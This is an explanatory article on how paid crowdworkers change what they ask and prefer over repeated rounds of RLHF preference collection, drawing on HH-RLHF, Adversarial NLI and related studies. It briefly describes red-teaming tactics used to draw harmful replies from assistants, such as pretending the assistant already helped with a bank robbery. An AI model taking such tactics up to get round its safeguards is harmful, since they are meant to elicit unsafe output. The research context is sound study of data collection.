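# How crowdworkers adapt to an AI assistant over repeated rounds of preference collection

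## How repeated preference collection works and where workers can change it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its replies. A company shows a person two replies to the same message, records which one the person prefers, and trains the model to write more replies of the preferred kind. Most of these people are paid, and many are crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks through an online marketplace. In conversational projects, they often also write the messages that the model answers.

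A preference collection project can run for weeks, with the same workers talking to successive versions of an assistant. They learn what it gets wrong, what it does reliably, and which requests let them finish a task fastest. As a result, what they write and what they prefer can change. *Worker adaptation* is a change of either kind in the same worker that comes from experience with the task or the assistant. This matters for training because the workers' messages determine which situations the assistant is trained for.

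### From one message to a new model

The best-documented case is HH-RLHF, the preference collection that Anthropic ran for an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. A worker opens a chat window and asks for help with any text-based task. Each message the worker writes is a *user turn*. The interface then shows two replies, either from one model or from two different ones. The worker picks the better reply, the conversation continues from it, and the worker writes the next user turn. Each recorded choice between two replies to the same conversation so far is a *comparison*. The worker also rates how strong the preference is, and Bai and colleagues exclude comparisons with the weakest rating.

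In red-teaming, an adversarial version of the task, the worker tries to get harmful replies from the assistant. In HH-RLHF, the red-teamer picks the *more* harmful reply, and the conversation continues from it.

The comparisons then train a *preference model* (also called a reward model), a network that takes in a conversation and a reply and returns a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

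P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If response A scores one point higher than the other, it is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The next step is to train the assistant, or *policy*. It writes replies to a set of user turns, the preference model scores each reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, write the goal as the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's replies have moved from those of a reference model.

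Workers also supply the user turns used to train the policy. Bai and colleagues extract these from the comparison data and add turns that a language model writes after seeing about ten good human examples. One worker's message can therefore enter training as the context of a comparison, as a prompt for the policy, and as an example for generating synthetic messages.

The new policy then goes back to the workers. One cycle of deploying models, collecting comparisons and retraining is a *round*. Another round is needed because a preference model is least reliable on replies better than those it was trained on, and the new policy writes such replies. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as a general rule that comparisons work best when the replies come from the current family of models. According to Lambert, a typical commercial contract delivers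 a batch of comparisons every week for about six weeks.

Teams also use comparisons to rank their models. A *win rate* is the fraction of comparisons in which workers prefer one model's reply to another's. An *Elo score*, a rating system borrowed from chess, places many models on one scale. If one model leads another by D points, its expected win rate against that model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or 64% for a lead of 100 points. Both measures depend on what workers happened to ask when comparing the models.

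### Who writes the turns, and how often the model changes

Letting workers write the prompts and repeating the rounds are separate decisions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran repeated cycles on a fixed list of Reddit posts, and the labelers only chose between summaries of them. Experience with the summariser could change which summaries the labelers preferred, but they had no way to ask it for anything different.

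*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent fixed list, drawn from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators judged only the last reply. Wang and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with those of other models, so the users' follow-up turns in longer conversations respond to replies that the annotator never sees. They suggest that ShareGPT's users, who contributed before April 2023, may have sent simpler multilingual requests because models at the time handled multilingual requests badly. If so, the list reflects how those users adapted to an older assistant.

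In a *single collection with one model*, workers write their own turns and the assistant does not change, so what they learn about it from experience stays true. In *iterated online collection*, workers write their turns over several rounds and talk to newly retrained models each time, so their knowledge goes out of date. A worker may keep probing a fault that the last round of training removed, or keep avoiding a task that the assistant can now do.

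One person could in principle write the prompts and another choose between the replies. Lambert mentions this as a guard against sycophancy, where a reply wins by pleasing the person who asked. But a conversation has to continue in real time, so collecting multi-turn data is impractical unless one person does both.

The words "online" and "offline" do not reliably show which design a project used. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls collection offline when every comparison comes from the original model, and online when collection and retraining continue as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, although it alternates large batches of comparisons with retraining. Bai and colleagues call much the same procedure online, but note that they train a new model each round, whereas online training conventionally means continuing to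 train the same model.

### Two routes from the assistant to the next question

Some notation keeps apart things that are easy to run together. In round t, worker w, who has experience n, writes user turn x after history h with probability

p_t(x | h, w, n)

The history h consists of the worker's earlier turns in the current conversation and the replies she chose. It is empty when she writes her opening turn. Experience n is what she brings from outside the conversation, namely how many conversations she has had, with which versions of the assistant, and how long she has been working today. A simple count of conversations can serve as a first approximation of n. The subscript t covers anything a round imposes on all workers, such as new instructions, different pay or a redesigned interface.

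The assistant can change x in two ways. First, its last reply is part of h, so a different reply draws a different follow-up. Second, its replies in earlier conversations helped form n, so an experienced worker may write something a newcomer would not, even with the same words on the screen. Only the second is worker adaptation. If a worker lost her memory of earlier conversations overnight, the first effect would remain and the second would disappear. If she kept her memory and last month's model were brought back, she would still write like someone who has spent a month at the task.

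Machine learning has a standard treatment of the first route. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) model a conversation in which the person's next turn is drawn from a distribution T that depends on the conversation so far. A policy trained on conversation histories partly written by an older model will receive different histories in use, a mismatch they call covariate shift. But T itself stays fixed, with no term for the round or the person's past. The user in their experiments is a language model playing a person, without weeks of experience.

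Formal accounts of the iterated loop are stricter still. Li and colleagues draw prompts from the same distribution ρ in every round, and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes an "unknown but fixed distribution". This assumption is reasonable for a list of Reddit posts, but when people write the turns as they go, both routes can break it, the second from the first message.

What an analyst sees is the workforce as a whole. The *user-turn distribution*, meaning how often each kind of user turn occurs in a round given the conversation before it, is an average over workers:

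q_t(x | h) = Σ_w s_t(w | h) · p_t(x | h, w, n_w)

Here n_w is worker w's experience at that point, and s_t(w | h) is her share of all the turns that follow history h. The average can change even if no worker adapts, because the shares s change when staff come and go or one worker triples her output. This is called *composition change*. It is called *self-selection* when the shares change because certain workers choose to stay or to do more. The effect of new instructions enters through the subscript t.

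The first route does not change q, because q is conditional on h. A better assistant changes how often each history comes up, but not what people write after it. In a dataset, hardly any two histories match word for word, so an analyst has to group them into kinds, and if the kinds are too broad, the first route can still affect the estimate of q. Opening turns avoid this problem because h is empty. No reply in the conversation can have prompted them, so any real change in them has to come from experience, from the mix of workers or from the round's conditions.

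### Targeting, templating and fatigue

*Targeting* means writing user turns about things the worker knows or believes the assistant does badly. For example, a worker who has noticed that the assistant loses count might write "Describe a thunderstorm in exactly 31 words." Red-teamers are asked to do this. On an ordinary helpfulness task, it may happen without anyone intending it, and the data can end up with more counting problems than ordinary users would send.

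*Templating* is the reuse of one sentence or task pattern with small substitutions. For example, a worker might write "Give me five tips for keeping orchids alive" in one conversation, then replace orchids with basil in the next and ferns in the one after. *Fatigue* is a decline in effort or care with time on task, within a session or over weeks. A worker who wrote two careful paragraphs in the morning might later write only "tell me about dogs."

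Evidence that a worker has adapted comes from the sequence of their messages, not from any single one, since a newcomer could write any of these messages in good faith. The categories also overlap. For example, a tired worker may fall back on a template that was originally a targeted question and once exposed a fault.

### When the preference moves and the question does not

Experience can also change which reply workers choose. *Label drift* occurs when workers' preferences between the same two replies to the same conversation change over time. Suppose long replies win 60% of comparisons in week 1 and 45% in week 5. Workers may have started asking quick factual questions, which suit short replies. Or they may be asking the same things as before but have lost patience with long replies, which would be label drift.

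In the first case, the preference model can fit both weeks with a single scoring function r, because r already takes the conversation as an input and the later data only cover different inputs. In the second case, no single r fits, because workers now give the opposite verdict on the same two replies to the same conversation. A model trained on the pooled comparisons would score those replies somewhere between the two verdicts.

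Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) model label drift formally in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They let the Bradley-Terry score depend on time, as r(x, a, t) for a reply a to a prompt x, and hold the distribution of prompts fixed. A shift in user turns is the opposite case, in which the prompts change and the scoring stays fixed. The causes of drift they list include new information, social influence and a change in who is being asked. The last of these, composition change, can change the labels even if no individual changes their mind. They simulate drift by switching between reward models and do not measure it in paid workers. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labeling shifts a person's own preferences.

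Workers' labels also affect the turns they write next. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation history, so workers who come to favour short replies will write their next turns in response to short replies.

### One worker in week 1 and week 5

Ruth, a hypothetical worker, is doing an ordinary helpfulness task. In week 1 she asks what to pack for a weekend camping trip. Neither reply accounts for rain, so she picks the longer list and asks about waterproofs. Later that day she asks what is on at her local cinema, and the assistant invents a programme. She asks for a 50-word birthday message and gets 80 words.

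By week 5 she has had about 300 conversations with five versions of the assistant. She asks about camping again, this time for her sister. The list now includes a raincoat, so she asks about stoves instead. That change came through h, and a new worker who saw the same list might well have asked about stoves too.

Ruth has not asked about the cinema since week 1. The current version would tell her that it cannot look up showtimes, which is an improvement, but her comparisons will never record it because she no longer asks. Her opening turns have filled up with requests for birthday messages of exactly 50 words, then 60, then 45, because she has seen the two replies differ in length, and replies that differ are easy to choose between. Both habits came through n. Her requests also get shorter around four in the afternoon.

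Suppose she sees the two packing lists from week 1 again, and this time she picks the shorter one. The question and the replies haven't changed, but a month of reading long lists has changed her choice.

All of this appears in the project's records as a week with fewer cinema questions, more word counts and shorter winning replies. The records could look much the same if Ruth had gone on holiday in week 4 and been replaced by a new colleague who liked word counts and short lists.

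## What Anthropic's HH-RLHF rounds recorded about their workers

HH-RLHF had most of the elements of Ruth's story. Workers wrote their own turns, a small group of them stayed with the project as the models changed, and in the last phase Anthropic replaced the assistant about once a week. But Bai and colleagues were studying the models, and their notes on the workers are scattered through a methods section, some footnotes and an appendix. Most of these notes describe conditions that could have changed what workers wrote or which replies they chose, but none measure how much either changed.

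### Three tranches, only one of them iterated

Bai and colleagues sort their comparisons into three batches, or tranches, by the kind of assistant the workers were talking to.

| Tranche | Assistant | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | A context-distilled model, with a preference model choosing among its drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
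| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The base assistant had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had used context distillation to train it to answer as though it had just read a set of exemplary dialogues. In *rejection sampling*, a context-distilled model drafted several replies, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the base tranche data selected among them by score.

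The base tranche was collected in a single stage with one model. Only the online tranche comes from iterated online collection, and it contains no red-team comparisons. Red-teamers produced 44,000 comparisons, 42,000 of them against the context-distilled model. They may well have learned that model's weak points, but these comparisons cannot show what red-teamers do when retraining removes a weak point they have been using. Any evidence of worker adaptation from the weekly rounds concerns ordinary helpfulness tasks and comes from less than a fifth of the helpfulness data.

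The week number is also a poor guide to what a worker had learned about the assistant, because in the final phase Bai and colleagues often deployed several policies at once. Some were snapshots from different points in training, some came from different weeks, and some were trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-team data. The researchers wanted to compare the models, and they also worried that RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, so that a single policy would yield monotonous data. A worker in week 4 could have met that week's policy in one conversation and an older one in the next, or been shown a reply from each in the same conversation.

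### A small workforce on two pay schemes

Anthropic began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Bai and colleagues then found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations and chose which "select" workers to keep, mainly by how sophisticated and varied the dialogues were. They also hired people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, after a similarly light check. According to the appendix, the select group had around 30 workers, about half from each platform. A larger general group on MTurk received mostly red-team tasks, on a less regular schedule.

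Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well, so they checked workers' writing and did not filter on the labels. They therefore kept workers because their turns were varied. If the turns in later tranches are more varied than those in the base tranche, this selection alone could explain the difference. They do not say when they made the select list, so it is unclear how much of the base tranche came before it.

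MTurk workers supplied about 80% of the datasets as a whole. Within the select group, they usually supplied 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons and Upwork staff supplied the rest, although the group had similar numbers of each. On average, an MTurk worker in the group therefore produced between four and six times as many comparisons as an Upwork worker.

Pay explains at least part of the gap. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task and Upwork staff by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay. The MTurk workers opted in to more work and had a reason to finish each conversation quickly. Anthropic aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and it raised the rate for rejection-sampling tasks when workers reported that those models were slow to answer. The move from the base tranche to rejection sampling therefore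 changed the waiting time, the piece rate and the quality of the replies, any of which could affect how much care a worker puts into a question.

A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, so the online tranche holds around 5,500 conversations. If the select group produced all of them, split between MTurk and Upwork in the usual proportions, the 15 or so MTurk workers averaged about 300 conversations each over the five weeks, and the 15 or so Upwork workers averaged between 55 and 75. The real spread was probably wide, and these rough estimates leave out the experience the same people had gained in earlier tranches.

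Anthropic's select workers each did an unusually large amount of work compared with annotators in a more recent project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset built by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. On the estimate above, the average MTurk worker in Anthropic's select group exceeded 249 during the online phase alone. Because the newer project spread its work over thousands of people, most of them had little time to adapt compared with the few in Anthropic's group.

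Anthropic also invited the select workers to a Slack channel, where its staff talked to them daily, announced new tasks, gave guidance and discussed difficult cases. A worker could hear about a fault in the assistant without running into it, and 30 people could take up the same idea on the same afternoon. In the notation introduced earlier, p_t(x | h, w, n), the effect of a Slack discussion falls partly under t, because the discussion reaches everyone in the group at the same time. Attributing every shared change to workers' private experience with the assistant would therefore overstate the effect of n.

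### Two caveats that pull in opposite directions

Bai and colleagues note that changes in their workforce made it harder to judge whether online training had succeeded. They write that the pool of workers changed during the project and that the quality of its work probably improved. They add that they generally discouraged repetition, so people who had done the task many times might have drifted toward "more esoteric interactions".

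If workers improved over time, online training would look better than it was. The later data would be better partly because better workers wrote it, but the improvement would be credited to the policies trained on that data. Esoteric conversations would tend to have the opposite effect. If veterans ask about stranger things than ordinary users do, the later data covers ordinary requests less well, and the later models are given a harder test. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. In a controlled comparison, Bai and colleagues trained on base data and on a mixture of all three tranches, using the same number of comparisons and the same training settings. They could not match the people or the user turns, since those came with the data.

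The remark about esoteric conversations is the closest the account comes to describing how workers adapted in ordinary user turns. It also suggests a mechanism other than targeting, templating and fatigue, which is that workers run out of ordinary topics. By her three-hundredth conversation, a worker told not to repeat herself has already asked about camping trips, birthday messages and most of the food in her fridge, all of which a newcomer can still use. Her questions would become odder even if she had learned nothing about the assistant and it had never changed. A rise in unusual questions across the tranches would therefore be weak evidence that workers were probing for faults.

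Both caveats are conjectures, however. The researchers write "probably" in one and "might" in the other, and they don't report topic counts, weekly ratings of writing quality, or a comparison of experienced workers with new ones.

When Bai and colleagues had workers compare context-distilled models of different sizes, the Elo scores were closer together than in Anthropic's earlier study of similar models. They attribute this mainly to no longer using a text-generation setting that excludes unlikely words. They also suggest that the workforce had changed, or that workers' expectations had changed because by then they were mostly talking to better, RLHF-trained models.

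The explanation based on workers' expectations is plausible. Someone used to good replies may find two poor ones equally disappointing and choose between them almost at random. This form of label drift would push win rates toward 50% and Elo scores closer together. But Anthropic's researchers offered three explanations for the compressed scores and favoured the technical one, so their account shows only that they considered label drift a real possibility.

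### What Anthropic told workers about the assistant

A worker may stop asking for cinema showtimes because she has learned from experience that the assistant invents them, or because she has read the instructions. For the helpfulness task, Anthropic linked to a page of worked examples that listed the assistant's typical failings: it had no internet access, often fabricated websites, made up statistics, and sometimes spoke as if it had a family or could go and look something up. One example was a request for the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, with a warning never to reward a reply that quoted an exact fare. A new worker could therefore know many of the assistant's faults before writing a single turn.

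Bai and colleagues observe that workers on the ordinary task often preferred replies containing broken links, although the instructions told them to treat any link with great suspicion. This suggests that warning workers about a fault did not reliably make them penalise it.

At what the appendix calls an intermediate stage, Anthropic went further and sent the select workers a Slack message with ideas for more advanced conversations. It had six suggestions for the helpfulness task:

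- have the assistant rewrite a text in another style or format, for instance as a summary with exactly two bullet points or entirely in capitals
- ask it who it is or whether it has a family, and encourage it to admit to being an AI
- paste in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and ask for a summary, quotations or answers to questions
- ask for a very short reply or a very long one, and reward the assistant for complying
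- have it write something in stages, with specific edits along the way
- ask for help with tasks that merely sound bad, such as turning an angry, foul-mouthed email into a friendly one

For red-teaming, the message recommended tactics such as pretending the assistant had already helped with a bank robbery and asking why machine screws belong in a pot of pasta. For helpfulness, it presented the ideas about rewriting as optional and encouraged people to try variations.

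This message seriously complicates the search for adaptation in the helpfulness data. Workers who had noticed that the assistant cannot count might be expected to set word limits, bullet counts and format rules, but so might workers who had read the message on Slack. Ruth's 50-word birthday messages could have either origin, and the text of the turn would be identical. The suggestion about length also applies to the labels, since it asks workers to reward compliance. The appendix dates the message only as "intermediate", so it could have arrived during any of the tranches and cannot be used to divide the data into before and after.

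During the online phase, Anthropic also changed the interface so that Upwork workers, but no others, could edit one of the assistant's replies. When a worker did so, Bai and colleagues recorded the edited reply as better than the original, instead of recording the worker's choice between two machine-written replies. They estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data, or fewer than 2,200 comparisons.

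At their usual share, Upwork workers would have supplied only about 3,300 to 4,400 of the online tranche's comparisons, so edits could make up half or more of their contribution. For each edit, the worker rewrote a reply instead of choosing between two, and the researchers assumed the new version was better. Comparing preferences in the online tranche with those in the base tranche would therefore mix two kinds of judgement.

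### Why peer review could not track quality

Researchers usually monitor labelers by giving several people the same items and checking how often they agree with each other and with a set of trusted answers. Bai and colleagues tried a version of this in which workers reviewed one another's conversations, rating each choice between replies and the conversation as a whole. Agreement between the worker who wrote a conversation and the one who reviewed it was a poor guide to the conversation's quality.

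"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" explains that as conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between replies became harder, so workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, this effect can be large even between two equally careful workers. If one asks easy questions, where the better reply leads by two points, a careful person picks that reply 88% of the time, and two people judging independently agree in 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of cases. If the other asks hard questions, where the better reply leads by only half a point, a careful person picks it 62% of the time, and agreement falls to about 53%, barely above chance. Dismissing the worker with the lower score would therefore remove the one who asks more interesting questions.

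The changing models also made agreement scores harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues call the comparisons "a moving target" because they kept updating the assistant. Suppose a worker's agreement score drops from 75% to 65% over five weeks. She may be tired or careless, she may have moved on to harder questions, or the newer models may be writing two good replies where the older ones wrote one good and one bad. The later tranches were harder for Anthropic's own preference model to predict. The project's managers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and the explanations call for opposite responses.

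The researchers then tried using workers' performance as reviewers to estimate their quality as authors, but the estimates did not match the researchers' own spot-checks either. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the workers was also low, at about 63% on some 320 comparisons from the base and rejection-sampling tranches, although the researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative. Bai and colleagues conclude that they got their results without sophisticated quality control, which is a fair conclusion about the models. But it means the project produced no trustworthy measure of worker quality to plot against experience. The researchers did trust their spot-checks, but these were informal readings, and they published no scores from them.

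### What the public files permit

Anthropic released the comparisons, and researchers have used them widely. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, use a harmless-base file and three helpfulness files, which correspond to the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, count 160,800 training pairs, of which 118,263 are helpfulness pairs, a number consistent with the sum of the three tranches. The public data is therefore still divided by tranche, at least for helpfulness.

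HH-RLHF contains much less information about its workers. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of the human values expressed in preference data, describes each record as having one column for the chosen text and one for the rejected text. That leaves no field for a worker identifier, platform or date, or for whether someone edited a reply. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets also omit annotators' identities. For one of them, HelpSteer2, it uses each annotation's position as a substitute. This would not work for HH-RLHF, where each comparison records a single choice by the person having the conversation, so there is no list of annotations to take positions from. The substitute also isn't meant to identify real people, so it could not track one worker from week 1 to week 5.

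The order of the HH-RLHF tranches is clear, but the online file pools about five weeks of work, which hides any changes that repeated collection may have produced from one round to the next. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by contrast, reports the dates of its two waves of collection, the first of which ran from 10 April to 5 May 2025.

A search turned up no published comparison of user turns across the three helpfulness files. Existing audits group the data differently. Chehbouni and colleagues compare helpfulness conversations with red-teaming ones and find almost no overlap in subject matter. The helpfulness conversations center on cooking, history and holidays, with words like "oregano" and "squash" standing out, while the red-team conversations center on piracy, relationships and alcohol. The comparison is between two tasks, and partly between two groups of people,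 since the general MTurk workers did mostly red-teaming. *SEAL* (2024) labels features and topics across all 160,800 training pairs together and finds, for instance, that 78% of chosen texts count as helpful, compared with 70% of rejected ones. Neither result shows whether people asked different things as the project went on.

An analyst could make the missing comparison with the existing files, starting with the opening turns. They would first have to rebuild the conversations, since one with four comparisons can appear as four records that share an opening. In the helpfulness task, each conversation continues from the chosen reply, so an analyst can link two records when the history of one contains the chosen text of the other. Deleting identical openings instead would also remove cases where a worker sent the same message twice. At four comparisons per conversation, rebuilding should yield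 roughly 11,000 openings from the base tranche, 13,000 from rejection sampling and 5,500 from the online rounds.

Some conversations would still be missing, because workers were told to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, and Anthropic excluded the weakest preferences. A short conversation in which every choice was close could therefore be left out entirely, including its opening turn. If later policies more often wrote two equally good answers to simple questions, those questions would become rarer in the data even if workers asked them just as often.

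Some 30 people probably wrote most of the openings in the online tranche, so one worker can noticeably change the share that make a particular request. A worker with 300 conversations supplies more than 5% of the openings. If she alone began asking for a fixed number of words, the share of such requests could rise by about five percentage points. That is ten times the standard error of the difference between the base and online tranches, calculated as if 10% of base openings made the request and every opening were an independent draw. Without worker identifiers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell a change in one worker from a small shift across the whole group.

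More information is public about the red-teamers. In August 2022 Anthropic released a separate set of red-team transcripts in which every record includes an anonymous number for the red-teamer and a flag for Upwork workers, but no date. An analyst can group those conversations by person and look for the templates that some red-teamers used. There is no comparable public release for the helpfulness data, which was where the weekly rounds took place.

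## How workers learn what the assistant does badly and what it does well

The closest measurement of paid workers learning a chatbot's faults comes from a red-teaming project two years older than HH-RLHF. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat with one of several bots and try to get unsafe replies from it. Each task was a conversation of 14 messages, counting both sides. The worker marked each bot reply as acceptable or not, and three other people later checked the marks. Many workers did the task more than once, so Xu and colleagues could test whether they improved with practice.

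### Practice and persistence in red-teaming

They used a logistic regression, which estimates how several predictors together change the odds of an outcome. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When the outcome is that an outside rater judged a bot reply "not OK", the fitted equation is:

log(odds) = −3.06 + 0.14 × (position in the conversation) + 0.04 × (tasks done so far) + 0.06 × (tasks eventually done) + 0.19 (if the worker had new instructions) + an adjustment for the bot

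Each message adds 0.14 to the log-odds of an unacceptable reply, which multiplies the odds by 1.15. The starting value of −3.06 corresponds to a 4.5% chance of an unacceptable reply. After ten more messages, the odds are about four times as high and the chance is about 16%. Each task a worker completes multiplies the odds by only 1.04, or about 1.5 over ten tasks, which would raise the chance from 4.5% to 6.5%. The percentages depend on which bot serves as the reference, so the multipliers are more useful.

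Xu and colleagues believe that success rises within a conversation because workers learn the bot's weak points. It could also rise without any learning. By the tenth message, the bot is replying to a history full of provocation, and these bots frequently copied their input, so a newcomer who took over then might get the same bad reply. Either way, the rise within a conversation is an effect of the history h, and only the rise across tasks is evidence for an effect of experience n.

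The same regression, applied to the workers' own messages, measures a change in user turns:

| Predictor | Bot reply unacceptable (outside raters) | Worker's own message unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.06 | −0.37 |
| Each further message in the conversation | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Each further task done | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Each task the worker eventually did | +0.06 | +0.01 (not significant) |
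| New instructions | +0.19 | −0.36 |

Over ten tasks, the odds that a worker's own message was unacceptable rose by a factor of 2.2, enough to raise the probability from 41% to 61%. Workers may have become better at targeting the assistant's weaknesses, or they may simply have become more comfortable being rude to a machine.

The workers' own marks on the bot's replies, which are labels, show little sign of drift. They rose by 0.03 per task, against 0.04 for the outside raters' marks, so experience did not seem to make workers quicker to call a reply unacceptable. New instructions that steered workers away from crude language had a much larger effect on these labels, raising the workers' own marks by 0.70 and the outside raters' by only 0.19. Judged by the outside raters' marks, the instructions had about the same effect as five tasks of practice.

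Some of the apparent skill of experienced workers was there from the start. Xu and colleagues ran a separate regression on each worker's first task only, when nobody had any practice, and found that workers who went on to do more tasks were already more successful. Every ten additional tasks a worker eventually did were associated with about 2.7 times higher odds of success on that first task. They suggest this is self-selection, because people who find they can trick the bot are more likely to come back.

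The main regression allows a rough split between the effect of practice and the effect of who stays. Between a worker on the last of eleven tasks and one who quit after a single task, the log-odds of success differ by 10 × 0.04 for practice and 10 × 0.06 for being the sort of person who stays. On this estimate, 60% of the gap existed before either worker had learned anything. A manager who plotted success against experience without controlling for who stayed would attribute the whole gap to learning. Controlling for the total number of tasks each worker did is still imperfect, because that total is only a stand-in for everything else that differs between workers.

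### When retraining removes the faults

In iterated collection, workers also have to keep up with a model that improves. In an early example, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers tried to fool a model over three rounds. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A worker received a passage and one of the three answers, wrote a statement to match, and immediately saw how the model classified it. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. Workers earned a bonus when other people confirmed that the model had made a mistake. After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data and deployed a stronger model.

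| Round | Share of examples that were confirmed model errors | Median attempts | Median seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 2 | 125 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 189 |
| 3 (Wikipedia passages only) | 6.9% | 5 | 190 |

The higher limit on attempts explains some of the rise in the middle column, but not the fall in the error rate. Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model, provided that annotator quality and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. If workers became better at finding faults, annotator quality did not stay constant, and the falling error rate understates how much the models improved. The averages don't show whether the same people came back for each round, so we can't tell from them how much anyone learned.

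Results from Nie and colleagues hint that workers found faults shared by similar models. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers drew a model at random from a group of similar ones at each turn, to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. Models of the kind used in those rounds still scored only about 20% on the resulting test examples, where guessing would give 33%. The low scores are partly due to the test sets containing only examples that a model got wrong, but a fault peculiar to one model would not have caused the others to fail. Training on the round 2 examples then raised the score on that round's test from 19% to 44%, but workers in round 3 found new errors, and the retrained model scored 20% on those.

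This suggests that when an assistant is retrained every week, some of what a worker knows about its faults goes out of date sooner than the rest. Retraining can remove the particular examples she has found, while broader weaknesses shared by the whole family of models carry over to the next version. Because Anthropic deployed several policies at once, shared weaknesses would also have been easier to learn than those of a single policy.

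Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe this learning from the worker's side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They entered a competition to write 100 questions about short passages that a fixed model would answer wrongly. Trial runs helped them form first hypotheses about the model's weaknesses, and they also found it useful to keep a rough record of what had worked. When one person worked alone, the success rate rose across sessions from zero to 44%, 50% and then 61%. Sessions with two people started at 57% and stayed near 60%. The solo sessions produced only 49 questions, and Romero Diaz and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from them.

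Two of their observations matter more for preference collection than the success rates. Many of their successful questions were unnatural, and they doubted that such questions would be useful in real life. They also noticed a flaw in how the platform scored answers and started writing questions to exploit it. Workers therefore learn the rules of the task as well as how the model behaves, and a change in their user turns may reflect either.

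Workers can also learn an assistant's faults from a description. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants wrote no prompts but decided when to override a model's answers. Participants given a description knew from the start how the model tended to fail, which the others needed time to notice. Their initial accuracy was also higher on two of the three tasks. Anthropic's list of failings could likewise have made newcomers' first messages more like those of experienced workers.

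### Moving toward requests that work

Workers who learn where a model fails also learn where it succeeds. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents what a user has learned as a function that marks each input T (true) if the user trusts the AI to handle it correctly and F (false) if not. The same experience can therefore lead a red-teamer to write inputs marked F and someone who wants a usable answer to write inputs marked T.

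The best evidence that users drift toward what a model does well comes from people making pictures for their own purposes. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from a public channel for Midjourney, which turns a text description into four images. After cleaning, they had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 people. They grouped consecutive prompts with enough words in common into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one person's attempts at one picture. Midjourney does not learn from the user during a thread, so any steady change in the prompts comes from the user.

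A user who likes one of the four images can request a larger version, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues treated this as a sign of success. Successful prompts averaged 16.7 words and the rest 14.8. The successful prompts also had longer sentences, more repeated words and more "magic words", which are stock phrases like "highly detailed" that users add to try to improve the image, and they were easier for a language model to predict. The differences were small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had requested the larger image 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

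Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for convergence in the 645 threads with at least ten prompts by averaging each feature at each step from the first prompt to the tenth. The features moved, with some fluctuation, toward the values typical of successful prompts. Threads whose last prompt was longer than their first had started short, the rest had started long, and both groups approached a similar range of lengths. Chance would produce some of this, because a thread that begins with an unusually short prompt has more room to grow than to shrink. The steady trends across all 645 threads are better evidence of convergence, although these threads are 0.6% of the total and come from people who kept trying.

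The trends may arise because users see the picture and realise that they left something out, or because they learn to write in a style that suits Midjourney. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by sorting the prompt features. Longer prompts, longer sentences and more complex grammar suggest added detail. Magic words, repetition and predictable wording suggest adaptation to the model, since they add little information. They conclude that both explanations probably apply, but don't estimate how much each contributes. The sorting is also imperfect, because longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway.

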